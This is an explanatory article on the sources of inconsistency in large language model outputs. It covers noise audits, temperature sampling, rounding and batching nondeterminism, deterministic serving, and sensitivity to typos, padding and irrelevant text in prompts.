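# Sources of output inconsistency in large language models: input errors, prompt wording and noisy training data

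## What counts as noise and how a language model produces an answer

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use them to answer questions, write software, mark essays and sort applications. A model can give different answers to the same question an hour apart, or solve a problem and then fail on it after a user adds a typing error or rephrases a sentence. Researchers often call this variation noise, a term with an exact meaning in the study of human judgment. Much of the vocabulary for measuring noise also comes from that field.

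### Bias and noise

The best-known account of noise is *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They divide the error in a set of judgments into bias and noise. Bias is the average error, or how far and in which direction the mean judgment lies from the right one. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments that ought to be the same. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the difference with five friends at a shooting arcade who share a rifle and fire one shot each. The team is biased if all the shots land in the same spot away from the bull's-eye, in which case an onlooker could guess where a sixth shot would go. The team is noisy if the shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye.

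To put both kinds of error on one scale, statisticians square each individual error and take the average, which gives the mean squared error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer doctors, restate the book's central equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise squared is the variance, the mean squared difference between the judgments and their average. The equation follows because each error is the sum of two differences, the judgment minus the average judgment and the average judgment minus the right answer. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because differences from a mean sum to zero.

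Take a crime for which the right sentence is 5 years, and two courts of four judges each.

| | Verdicts (years) | Mean | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 6, 8, 7, 7 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Court B | 3, 11, 7, 7 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

Both courts are too harsh by 2 years on average, but Court B's mean squared error is more than two and a half times as large. Bias accounts for 4 of the 4.5 points in Court A and for 4 of the 12 in Court B. Most of Court B's error comes from the 11-year sentence, which misses by 6 years and contributes 36 of the 48 points in the sum of the four squared errors. Squaring is a choice that gives large misses much more weight, so one miss of 6 years counts as much as nine misses of 2 years.

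The variance can be calculated without knowing the right answer. Someone who didn't know that 5 years was correct could still work out the variances of 0.5 and 8 from the verdicts, but not the bias. This makes it practical to run a noise audit, in which several judges decide the same cases, or one judge decides them repeatedly, and the auditor measures how far the verdicts scatter. Nesterak recounts in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent and found a difference closer to 55 percent. An audit needs many verdicts because scatter is a property of a set, and nobody can tell from one 7-year sentence that noise produced it.

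### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Level noise is a difference in judges' overall severity, as when one judge consistently gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges react to particular cases, as when a generally harsh judge is lenient with white-collar criminals. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers at different times. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

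Suppose two judges each sentence a burglar and a fraudster. If the first gives 4 and 8 years and the second gives 6 and 10, the second judge is 2 years harsher both times, and all of the disagreement is level noise. If the first gives 4 and 10 and the second gives 6 and 8, both average 7 years and the level noise is zero, but each defendant's sentence still depends on who hears the case. That is pattern noise. The squares add up here too. Wahid and colleagues give the total, which the book calls system noise, as

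system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The pattern term includes occasion noise. With only one verdict per judge and case, an auditor cannot separate a judge's lasting quirks from the effects of a bad morning unless the same judge hears the same case again.

A language model with one set of instructions is the nearest equivalent to a judge. Level noise corresponds to differences in average severity between models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve LLM judges (language models that score, rank or decide cases), found a spread of 219 points in average severity when the models marked essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Pattern noise corresponds to differences in how models judge particular cases. Two models may be equally generous overall and still disagree about which essay is better. Occasion noise corresponds to differences between reruns of one model on the same prompt.

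Kishore's (2026) tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners' writing, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates these same quantities using generalizability theory, a branch of statistics. In that theory, a main effect shifts all items (the questions or cases in a test set) alike, while an interaction shifts some items one way and others another. In these terms, level noise is a main effect of the judge, and pattern noise is an interaction between judge and case.

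The comparison between human judges and language models is inexact in two ways. First, a judge's verdicts can vary with fatigue or the weather, but a model given exactly the same text starts from the same state each time, so differences between reruns must have another source. Second, prompt wording has no obvious counterpart in a courtroom. Kishore treats it as a separate source of noise, with a main effect (one wording raises every score) and an interaction (one wording favours some responses over others). A study that counted rewordings as reruns would report more occasion noise than one that kept the wording fixed.

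### Which answers ought to agree

None of these quantities is defined until someone decides which cases to treat as equivalent. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony stresses that noise is "unwanted" variation. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, but in other settings variation does no harm and may even be welcome. Variation in a language model's answers is welcome when a novelist asks repeatedly for an opening line, but not when a nurse asks repeatedly for the maximum dose of a drug.

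In generalizability theory, the researcher makes this decision explicit by first naming the conditions that count as equally acceptable. Only differences between those conditions are error. Under Kishore's rules, two prompts that convey the same marking scheme in different words are equally acceptable. A prompt that adds a marking criterion is a different instrument, so the change in scores it causes is not noise.

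The decision can change the amount of noise even when the ratings stay the same. Kishore uses artificial data in which three models rate 120 responses under four wordings of the prompt. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in the averaged scores that reflects lasting differences between responses rather than error. If the three models stand in for any competent model, their disagreements about which responses are better count as error, and the coefficient is .93 with one run per model and wording. If the researcher cares only about how these three models rate the responses, those disagreements no longer count as error and the coefficient rises to .98.

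A careless definition can also register noise where there is none. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, describe this problem in a formula that averages the labels for each question and then takes the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of those averages. If people labeled 100 sentences as plausible or implausible and agreed on every one, the formula would return 0.49 for a split of 60 plausible and 40 implausible sentences, and 0.3 for a split of 90 and 10. Both values reflect real differences between the sentences. Kejriwal and colleagues propose instead measuring the scatter of labels within each question and then how much that scatter differs between questions. This measure is zero under perfect agreement, but it is also zero if people split evenly on every question, so a low value doesn't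 prove that they agreed.

### From a prompt to an answer

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony recommends algorithms as a remedy for noise because an unchanged algorithm gives the same judgment on the same case. This is true of a checklist or a scoring formula. A language model is also an algorithm, but most services deliberately include a random step when they run it.

The model's input is the prompt, which is all the text it receives. The prompt includes the user's question, any documents or worked examples, and often a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator adds and the user does not see. Two prompts can therefore differ even when the user types the same words. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies hidden system prompts that include the current date, so the same question typed on two days produces two different prompts.

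Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a very large mathematical function that computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of this process.

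Randomness enters when the program selects a token. It usually draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If *s* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" as an example. If a model scored "eggs" at 2, "butter" at 1 and "milk" at 0, and we ignored all other tokens, then at a temperature of 1 "eggs" would have a probability of 67 percent, "butter" 24 and "milk" 9. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise "eggs" to 87 percent, and raising it to 2 would cut "eggs" to 51. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always takes the most probable token. Engineers call this greedy decoding, and *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance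 for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes it as deterministic in theory.

The chance of choosing a less probable token accumulates over a long answer. If the most probable token had a 99 percent chance at every step, the model would choose it at all 100 steps of a 100-token answer only about 37 percent of the time. After the first departure, the model computes every later probability from a different text. The departure may be harmless, such as a synonym, or it may lead to a different conclusion.

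The scores depend on the model's weights, billions of internal numbers that developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of unlabelled text, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its Claude models. The resulting model is not very good at answering questions or following instructions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. One form of fine-tuning is preference training. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers and the developer updates the model "to produce higher-ranked responses", in the words of the Third Bit glossary. The records of those choices are called preference data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly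 come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so mistakes in these smaller data sets deserve attention as well as mistakes in the pretraining text.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer releases an update, so contradictions in the training data cannot, on their own, make its answers change from one day to the next. They can, however, leave the model's probability split between conflicting answers. If the training data gives two dates for the same battle equally often, the model may assign each about half of the probability. A random draw or a trivial change to the prompt then determines which date the user sees.

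### A common explanation and its citations

*A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions* (Ng, Reese and Zeneli, 2025) examines whether LLMs vary in their judgments as people do. The paper came out of a hackathon with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Ng, Reese and Zeneli give a short version of an explanation common in writing on AI: noise often refers to inconsistencies in the input, noisy training data and sensitivity to differences between prompts. By contrast, they write, "noise in LLM judgments is a less discussed topic". They cite one work from 2024 for each of the three sources, but none is a good match for the source it is meant to support.

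*Origins of noise in both improving and degrading decision making*, by Shen, Nguyen, Wilson, Glimcher and Louie, is cited for inconsistent input, but it is about biological decision-making, not what happens when an AI system receives faulty input.

For noisy training data they cite Kejriwal and colleagues, who audited benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with answer keys written by people. The auditors collected new labels for each question from several people, in a laboratory and on a crowdsourcing site, to measure how much the labels varied. This variation changed ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4 percent. It affects a model's score but not its answers, because the model never learned from those labels.

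The third citation, *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024), comes closest because it tests changes to prompts, though not to their wording. The prompts contain worked examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The researchers inserted irrelevant or false steps into the reasoning but left the questions and answers correct. One example adds 86 and 57 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The corrupted version includes an irrelevant sum, "13+8=21", but still reaches the correct total of 154. Accuracy fell when models had to learn from such examples. This shows an effect of bad material in the prompt, but it doesn't show what happens when two prompts make the same request in different words.

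The weak citations do not make the explanation in Ng and colleagues false. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) also warns that responses can shift dramatically when a user rewords a prompt slightly, misspells a word or adds a stray space. The larger problem is that the explanation leaves out the random draw of tokens and the computation that comes before it. The guide treats sensitivity to the input separately from non-determinism, which covers random steps in the computation and changes in the outside data that a system consults. Computers round their numbers, and the rounding can depend on which other users' requests the machine processes in the same batch. In the recipe example from *Stochastic CHAOS*, a tiny difference of this kind is enough to turn "eggs" into "butter" at a temperature of zero. *Dating the Model* reviews research that identifies further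 sources of inconsistency, including random seeds (the numbers that start a random-number generator), numerical precision and differences in hardware.

The omission matters for the experiment that Ng and colleagues then ran. They gave two models the facts of 40 United States Supreme Court cases, 20 times each, with the same prompt every time. The input, wording and training were constant, so any variation in the verdicts had to come from sampling or computation, the two sources missing from their list. They found almost no variation. They did not test small changes to the prompt, which is one of the sources they do list, but suggested doing so in later work.

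## Different answers to an identical prompt

Other researchers who repeated a prompt exactly have seen far more variation than Ng and colleagues did, even with random sampling turned off. Anyone who studies typing errors or rewording needs to know how much variation to expect from repetition alone, because an answer that changes after a typing error is added might have changed anyway.

### Random draws and seeds

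The most obvious source of variation is the random draw that selects each token. Suppose a model has to answer a legal question in one word and scores "Yes" at 2, "No" at 1.5 and "Possibly" at 0.5. The temperature formula gives these probabilities:

| | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 55% | 92% |
| No | 1.5 | 33% | 8% |
| Possibly | 0.5 | 12% | 0.05% |
| Chance that two runs agree | | 42% | 86% |

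The last row is the sum of the squared probabilities, since two runs agree when both draw the same token.

Software can repeat a random draw because the same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on AI agents, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) compare this to a computer simulation of chance events, which replays exactly if the seed, program and arithmetic stay the same. Users of commercial services can often set the seed but usually cannot control the arithmetic.

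### Why temperature zero still varies

A model's output for an identical prompt often varies even at a temperature of zero, where no token is chosen at random, because computers round numbers during calculations.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, explains the problem with a toy number format that keeps only three digits. In this format, 1230 plus 23.4 is 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits. Since every addition rounds, the order of the additions matters. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010. Real formats keep more digits but also round. In the article's example, eight numbers that should sum to zero give 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

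A language model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums, computed on graphics processors (GPUs) with many cores working at once. The operations that produce a model's answer do not normally depend on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that answers differ because the cores add their results in whatever order they finish.

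To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, so an identical prompt can be part of a different batch each time. The server's software decides how to divide up the additions partly based on the batch's size. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Engineers call an operation batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch, and many of the fastest operations lack this property.

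A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers, but each user sees only their own request, so the answers seem to vary for no reason. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested this account on small models. When a text was run alone twice, no token changed. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 all disturbed the scores to exactly the same extent, which suggests that the software used the same order of addition for all three. The paper concludes that the disturbance comes from a small set of alternative arithmetic paths and not random noise, although a user cannot choose the path.

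### From a rounding difference to a different text

A rounding difference changes the next token only if it reverses the order of the two highest scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small model's choice of next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, with each text run alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 points, or 0.19 percent. All 62 were among the 4.3 percent of points where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a second test, which compared number formats, 320 choices changed in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, and 45 changed in float16, which keeps more digits. None changed in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computation.

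If each token independently had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 43 percent chance of at least one change.

Once two answers to the same prompt differ by one token, the rest of the text usually diverges too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a model one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

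Thinking Machines Lab observed the whole process in a large model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. The 992 must have later diverged into at least 72 versions. With batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 texts were the same.

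In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (January 2026) measured how token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models 50 times on each of four kinds of chip, with other questions in the batch. About 90 percent of the token probabilities hardly changed. On every model and chip, the changes were concentrated in tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. The raw scores varied by similar amounts across the whole probability range, so the pattern must come from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 points. This may be why Ng and colleagues saw so little variation. If their models put nearly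 all the probability on one verdict, rounding could hardly affect it.

Fu and colleagues also expect rounding to matter at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities the program uses to draw each token. This effect is small compared with the randomness of the draw itself. A shift of 2.5 percentage points changes the token in about 2.5 percent of draws, whereas two independent draws between two equally likely tokens differ half the time. Their models had at most 12 billion weights and each ran on a single chip, so larger systems may behave differently.

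### How often the answer itself changes

Two texts can differ and still give the same answer. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how often repeated runs agreed in their text and in their answers. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tests, ten times each, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed seed. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same option in all ten on half of the questions. On some tests, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percent between the best and worst of the ten runs, and longer answers were less stable.

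The paper also reports gaps of around 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. The researchers calculated these figures by taking the most or least favourable of the ten answers to each question, and no single run scored that high or that low. They could only guess at the cause of the inconsistency because they could not see inside the commercial services they used. Their guess was a good one, since one of the models gave deterministic output when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations.

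More recently, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detent* that varying only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for running models, changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. This figure should be lower than a count of disagreements over ten runs, because the test covered only two conditions and fairly easy questions.

Suppose a researcher adds typing errors to those problems and finds that 4 percent of the answers change. With a background rate of 2.5 percent, the errors may explain less than half of the changes. Rerunning the unaltered prompts provides a control, but the conditions have to match closely. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed more than half of the steps in texts of 384 tokens and none in texts of 512. A researcher who ran the control only on the longer texts would wrongly conclude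 that the model was stable.

### Reused results and compressed models

Caching, like batching, is a shortcut that can change the arithmetic. Each new request in a long conversation repeats everything that came before, so servers cache the intermediate results for the earlier text and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) measures how this affects an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools. The researchers sent every request on its own, at a temperature of zero, to exclude the effects of batching and sampling. Without reuse, a second run of 80 tasks reproduced the first exactly in all ten set-ups, down to the probability of every token. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B departed from its original course in 37.4 percent of tasks.

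Divergence became much more common with quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, 82.5 percent of tasks diverged. The measurements favour larger rounding differences, rather than more near-ties between tokens, as the explanation. Between 16-bit and 3-bit weights, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, while the disturbance from the cache grew 4.9-fold. Converting the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their coarse values but let the software use its ordinary arithmetic, reduced divergence to 33.4 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from the special arithmetic for compressed weights, at least in llama.cpp, the program tested.

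None of this made the model measurably worse. On 500 school mathematics problems at four bits, reuse changed the text of 45.4 percent of the answers, but only 12 switched between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a split that chance could easily produce.

The agent tasks were too hard for these models to show whether success rates changed, but small differences can have larger consequences in such tasks. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and passes the case to a human in a third. Each run then receives different information. A live database or web page may also change between runs, and a fixed seed doesn't prevent that.

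### The cost of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant operations remove the variation caused by batching but cannot use some of the fastest ways of dividing the work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with normal software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang later the same month.

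Gond and colleagues found that this mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second on large offline workloads. The slowdown was greater when only one of 11 simultaneous requests required repeatable output. The rate fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 because the whole batch had to use the slower operations. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then checks them by recomputing them in blocks of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token fails the check, the system goes back to the last good one and continues from there. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

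The slowdown has shrunk further since. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed sizes and reports 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant methods. By November, Xin and colleagues had cut the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal on two models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM. Speed is no longer a strong objection where such systems are available.

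The built-in deterministic modes also do not guarantee deterministic output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always produce bit-for-bit identical scores. On one Llama model, three of the four deterministic set-ups tested in vLLM and SGLang passed every check. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four failed some checks of every kind, including changes of batch. These failures do not necessarily mean that users would have seen different answers, because tiny differences in scores often don't change which token is chosen.

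### Repeatable answers and well-founded ones

Some researchers think that engineers should not try to remove the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that a single fixed answer hides that distribution. A rare but dangerous output may never appear in a test that runs each prompt once. Some methods for hard mathematics problems also depend on variation, because they sample many solutions and take the most common result.

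These are good reasons not to judge a model by one answer at a temperature of zero, but much weaker reasons against deterministic serving, which also works at higher temperatures. The sampler that Gond and colleagues take from SGLang computes its random numbers from a seed, so a user can draw 100 answers with 100 seeds and later replay any of them. Rounding noise adds nothing useful to this, since it depends on other customers' traffic. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself separates deliberate sampling from rounding noise, and calls for variation that reflects "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise". Disagreement between reruns is a clue to the model's uncertainty, because it occurs mostly where two tokens nearly tie, but the token probabilities from a single run show the same near-ties.

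The paper is more convincing when it shows that a fixed answer can hide a near-tie. In one version of its recipe example, "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A deterministic server would write "eggs" every time. A noise audit based on reruns would find zero variance, which a reader might mistake for confidence, although the two words were almost equally probable. If the two tokens were "approve" and "refuse" in a loan decision, deterministic serving would remove the occasion noise, and the applicant would get the same verdict every time. The decision would still be as arbitrary as before, and a stray space in the file might be enough to reverse it.

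Training can make a model more repeatable but less accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to widen the gap between their two highest-scoring tokens, whether or not the top one was correct. On school mathematics problems, the share of texts that changed with batching fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

An even split between tokens does not always indicate uncertainty about the answer, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable birthplaces for Feynman. A better test is to sample many complete answers at a temperature above zero and count how many share each meaning. If 55 of 100 answers approve a loan and 45 refuse it, the model gives little support for either decision, whichever one it produces at a temperature of zero. A count of 99 to 1 would show a firm preference, but the preference could still be mistaken.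 Qin and colleagues point out that their definition of determinism does not require the output to be correct, so a model that gives the same wrong drug dose 100 times out of 100 meets it.

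## Errors and irrelevant material in the input

A deterministic server repeats its answer only when it receives exactly the same text, and two people with the same question rarely type it identically. Some differences between their prompts are defects, such as typing errors, stray characters, irrelevant passages and worked examples with mistakes in them. Others are choices between equally correct phrasings, such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and "Name the capital of Peru".

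Defects and rewordings call for different remedies. An operator can try to repair a garbled prompt or ask the user what it means, but a correct rewording has nothing to repair. A changed answer after a rewording reflects a weakness in the model, because the prompt still contains all the same information. This is not necessarily true after a defect, which may destroy or replace information that the answer depends on.

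### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested both defects and rewordings. The researchers made 15 kinds of change, sorted into four groups, to questions from well-known tests. Six of the tests are multiple-choice, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers ran these six on two commercial models and six open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the largest fall in average accuracy, in percentage points, from any single change in each group.

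| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typing errors, missing small words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
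| Paraphrase | new vocabulary, new syntax, free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Errors within words lowered every model's score more than paraphrases did. Claude's 6.5-point drop came from runs of extra spaces, while typing errors alone lowered its score by 4.3 points. The error rate was high, since the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error. The paraphrases may have been unusually easy to read, because GPT-4o wrote them and tends to standardise language.

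GPT-5 is the exception on paraphrases, but it lost at least 3.5 points from every type of change except padding. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, while no other model lost much more than one point from them. Because the losses are so uniform, they may have a cause other than the particular changes. The estimate for paraphrases is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points when the researchers resampled the six tests.

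To check that the changes preserved meaning, the team had an LLM judge examine 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes. Each question had to keep the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. Five failed because the changes damaged critical words, for example by splitting "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94 percent of the time.

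The other two tests require longer answers, and the team ran only Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on them. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes cut Qwen's accuracy from 37.2 to 0.9 percent and Llama's from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their programs, which then failed to run.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. Llama solved only 53.8 percent of the unaltered problems, and augmentation raised this by 11.8 points. Yet *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 percent for the same model on 100 of these problems. The format of the answers may explain part of the gap. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common scoring software takes the last number in a response as the answer and so marks some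 correct solutions wrong. If that happened here, a change to the prompt could raise the score without improving the model's arithmetic.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. An altered ranking can mean only that two neighbours swapped places, and some of these models started less than 2 points apart. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, better measures the size of the effect. One swap of neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Typing errors lowered it to 0.82 on average, about as much as three such swaps, and blank lines at the ends of the prompt lowered it to 0.63. Rankings were more stable when the prompt included worked examples.

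### Variation between questions and within them

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the changes to the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *m* be the model's average over everything, and *mᵢ* its average over all versions of question *i*. Then

*Y* − *m* = (*Y* − *mᵢ*) + (*mᵢ* − *m*)

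Squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross term, as it did for bias and noise, and leaves

total variance = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of the four. Its accuracy is 75 percent, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The within-question variance is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125, so the brittleness score is two thirds. Adding a third question that the model always gets wrong lowers the score to one third, even though its answers to the first two have not changed. The score therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

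In Brittlebench, the within-question share was roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds on the effect of the changes because the researchers ran each version once and assumed that reruns would hardly differ, so any variation from sampling or rounding counts as an effect of the prompt. They also note that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise the share, which is one reason it exceeds other estimates. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer versions have since replaced both commercial models.

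### Irrelevant text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used repeated runs to separate the effect of a defect from ordinary variation. For each test question, they sampled 20 answers to the question alone and 20 with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of it, two for each of ten different texts. They estimated how large a change would appear by chance by repeatedly splitting the answers to the unaltered questions into mock groups, then subtracted that estimate from their measurements.

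GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four tests, but the chance of a correct answer to an individual question rose or fell by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points, depending on the test. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 4 to 12 points. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26 points. In generalizability theory, this is a large interaction with a small main effect, so a study that reported only average accuracy would miss most of the effect.

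The gibberish affected different questions in different models. On the two tests with a reported correlation, the average correlation between models was zero. Ambiguity in the questions did not predict the changes. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted the size of the change, but not whether it would help or hurt.

These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low greatly reduced the instability, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce the losses on the worst-affected questions.

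Reasoning seems to help less when the irrelevant text is plausible. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), describes a model that correctly calculated Jessica's age as 24, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The model failed after researchers added that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age 20 years ago. Made-up words are easy to dismiss, but a solver has to work out that the father's age is irrelevant.

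### When a changed answer is a fault

If a typo changes the number of eggs a farmer collects from 16 to 61, a model that calculates with 61 has answered the question it received correctly. This affects how to interpret the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who swapped neighbouring characters in 10 percent of the words in GSM8K problems. Among problems that four small models had solved in their clean form, the flip rate was 77 percent when a swap hit a numeral and 33 percent otherwise.

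The paper describes its changes as preserving the intended meaning, but a reader who sees only 61 cannot tell that the original number was 16. Prompts with different numbers pose different problems, so different answers to them are not evidence of inconsistency. The 33 percent figure is a fairer measure of the models' weakness, although it may include some answers that would have changed on a rerun. Romanou and colleagues avoided much of the problem with altered numbers by keeping typing errors out of equations.

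People can usually still read a misspelled word, but the model receives tokens, not letters, and a misspelling such as "expkains" breaks into fragments that the model has rarely seen. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the fragments with the tokens of the original word, accuracy returned to normal. Inserting "um" or "you know", which adds familiar tokens, hardly affected accuracy. The location of the error also matters. Swaps in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 points, while swaps in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by 2.5, a drop that could be due to chance.

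If the correct answer is still clear despite a typo, as with "expkains", a changed answer is a fault. The broken programs on HumanEval are also faults, because a programmer who types "numbe r" still wants code that runs. If the error is noticeable but leaves the meaning unclear, as when a missing "of" makes a quantity ambiguous, the best response may be to ask the user, although a multiple-choice test gives no credit for doing so.

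Automatically correcting input errors is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues tried a spell-checker, which helped with mistyped keys but did harm when letters were swapped, because it picked the wrong dictionary words. They also asked a small Llama model to correct its own prompts. Its accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 73 to 13 percent because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

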